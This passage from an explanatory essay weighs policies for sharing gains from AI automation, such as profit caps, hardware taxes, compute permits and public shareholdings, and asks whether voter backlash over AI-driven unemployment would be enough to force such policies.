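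Even if the shift comes, early rules may fit it badly. OpenAI designed its profit cap for a world with one dominant AI company. If Growiec and colleagues are right, a government that tied the public's income to a tax on AI software might find that nearly all the income had moved from software to the owners of hardware. The West Coast dockworkers made a related mistake when they sold their work rules for a fixed sum before anyone knew how much the new machines would save.

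Rules may also drive investment away or prevent useful work. Suppose an investment has a 1% chance of returning 300 times the money and otherwise returns nothing. On average, it returns three times the money invested. If a rule caps the return at 100 times, investors only get their money back on average, and few would take the risk. If the money would have gone to developing a medicine, patients would be worse off too.

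Governments could tax things that cannot move, such as land, but Growiec and colleagues report that natural resources account for less than 5% of all income. They also discuss a proposal to make companies buy permits before building robots or computing capacity. Permits would be harder to evade than a tax on finished machines, but a company could still build in a country that didn't require them. Growiec and colleagues therefore think many such policies would need international cooperation.

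These objections are stronger against some schemes than others. A percentage share in companies requires fewer guesses than a fixed payment, because its value rises or falls with AI's success. A conditional scheme costs little if its conditions are never met. The objections are also weaker against preparation, and the essay itself recommends better data and conditional rules that governments could design now.

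Its author also objects to letting AI companies write the terms, because an offer from them resembles a settlement that one side proposes before the other has organized or decided what it wants. In this view, lasting social contracts come from pressure by the people they affect. Strikes and more radical movements pressed the American government as it drew up the New Deal in the 1930s, and Britain's post-war welfare state followed the mobilization of the whole population for war.

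### Whether angry voters would be enough

If that is right, the public may not need a scheme in advance, because voters will demand one when they are hurt. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts a serious backlash if American unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI. It cites estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each additional point of unemployment. A two-point loss would have changed the result in 2024. People also react to what happens to their friends, neighbours and children, so the anger could spread far beyond those who lose their jobs.

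By May 2026 there was little sign of this backlash. In a poll on the most important issue facing the country, at most 1% of Americans named AI. Most state bills on AI and work dealt with employee monitoring or automated hiring, not mass unemployment. According to the essay, much harsher demands are likely if jobs do disappear, such as bans on using AI in some industries or a requirement that workers consent to automation.

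The two-point threshold is a guess, and the essay presents it as one. The estimates behind it come from periods when jobs and economic growth mostly fell together, and voters may react differently to job losses during a boom. If people who lose their jobs leave the workforce, the unemployment rate may not rise by two points. Voters who punish the party in power also have to choose another, which may not have a better plan.

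The historical examples only partly support the prediction. They show that people with leverage can win a great deal. The strikers of the 1930s could stop car production, and Britain's wartime government could not have fought without soldiers and factory workers. Voters who had lost their jobs to AI would still have their votes, and for a time they might be better organized and more willing to protest than they are now. They could use that time to win a generous law, but the law would have to survive after they could no longer disrupt the economy. A later government could cut a yearly payment won this way more easily than it could take away shares the public already owned.
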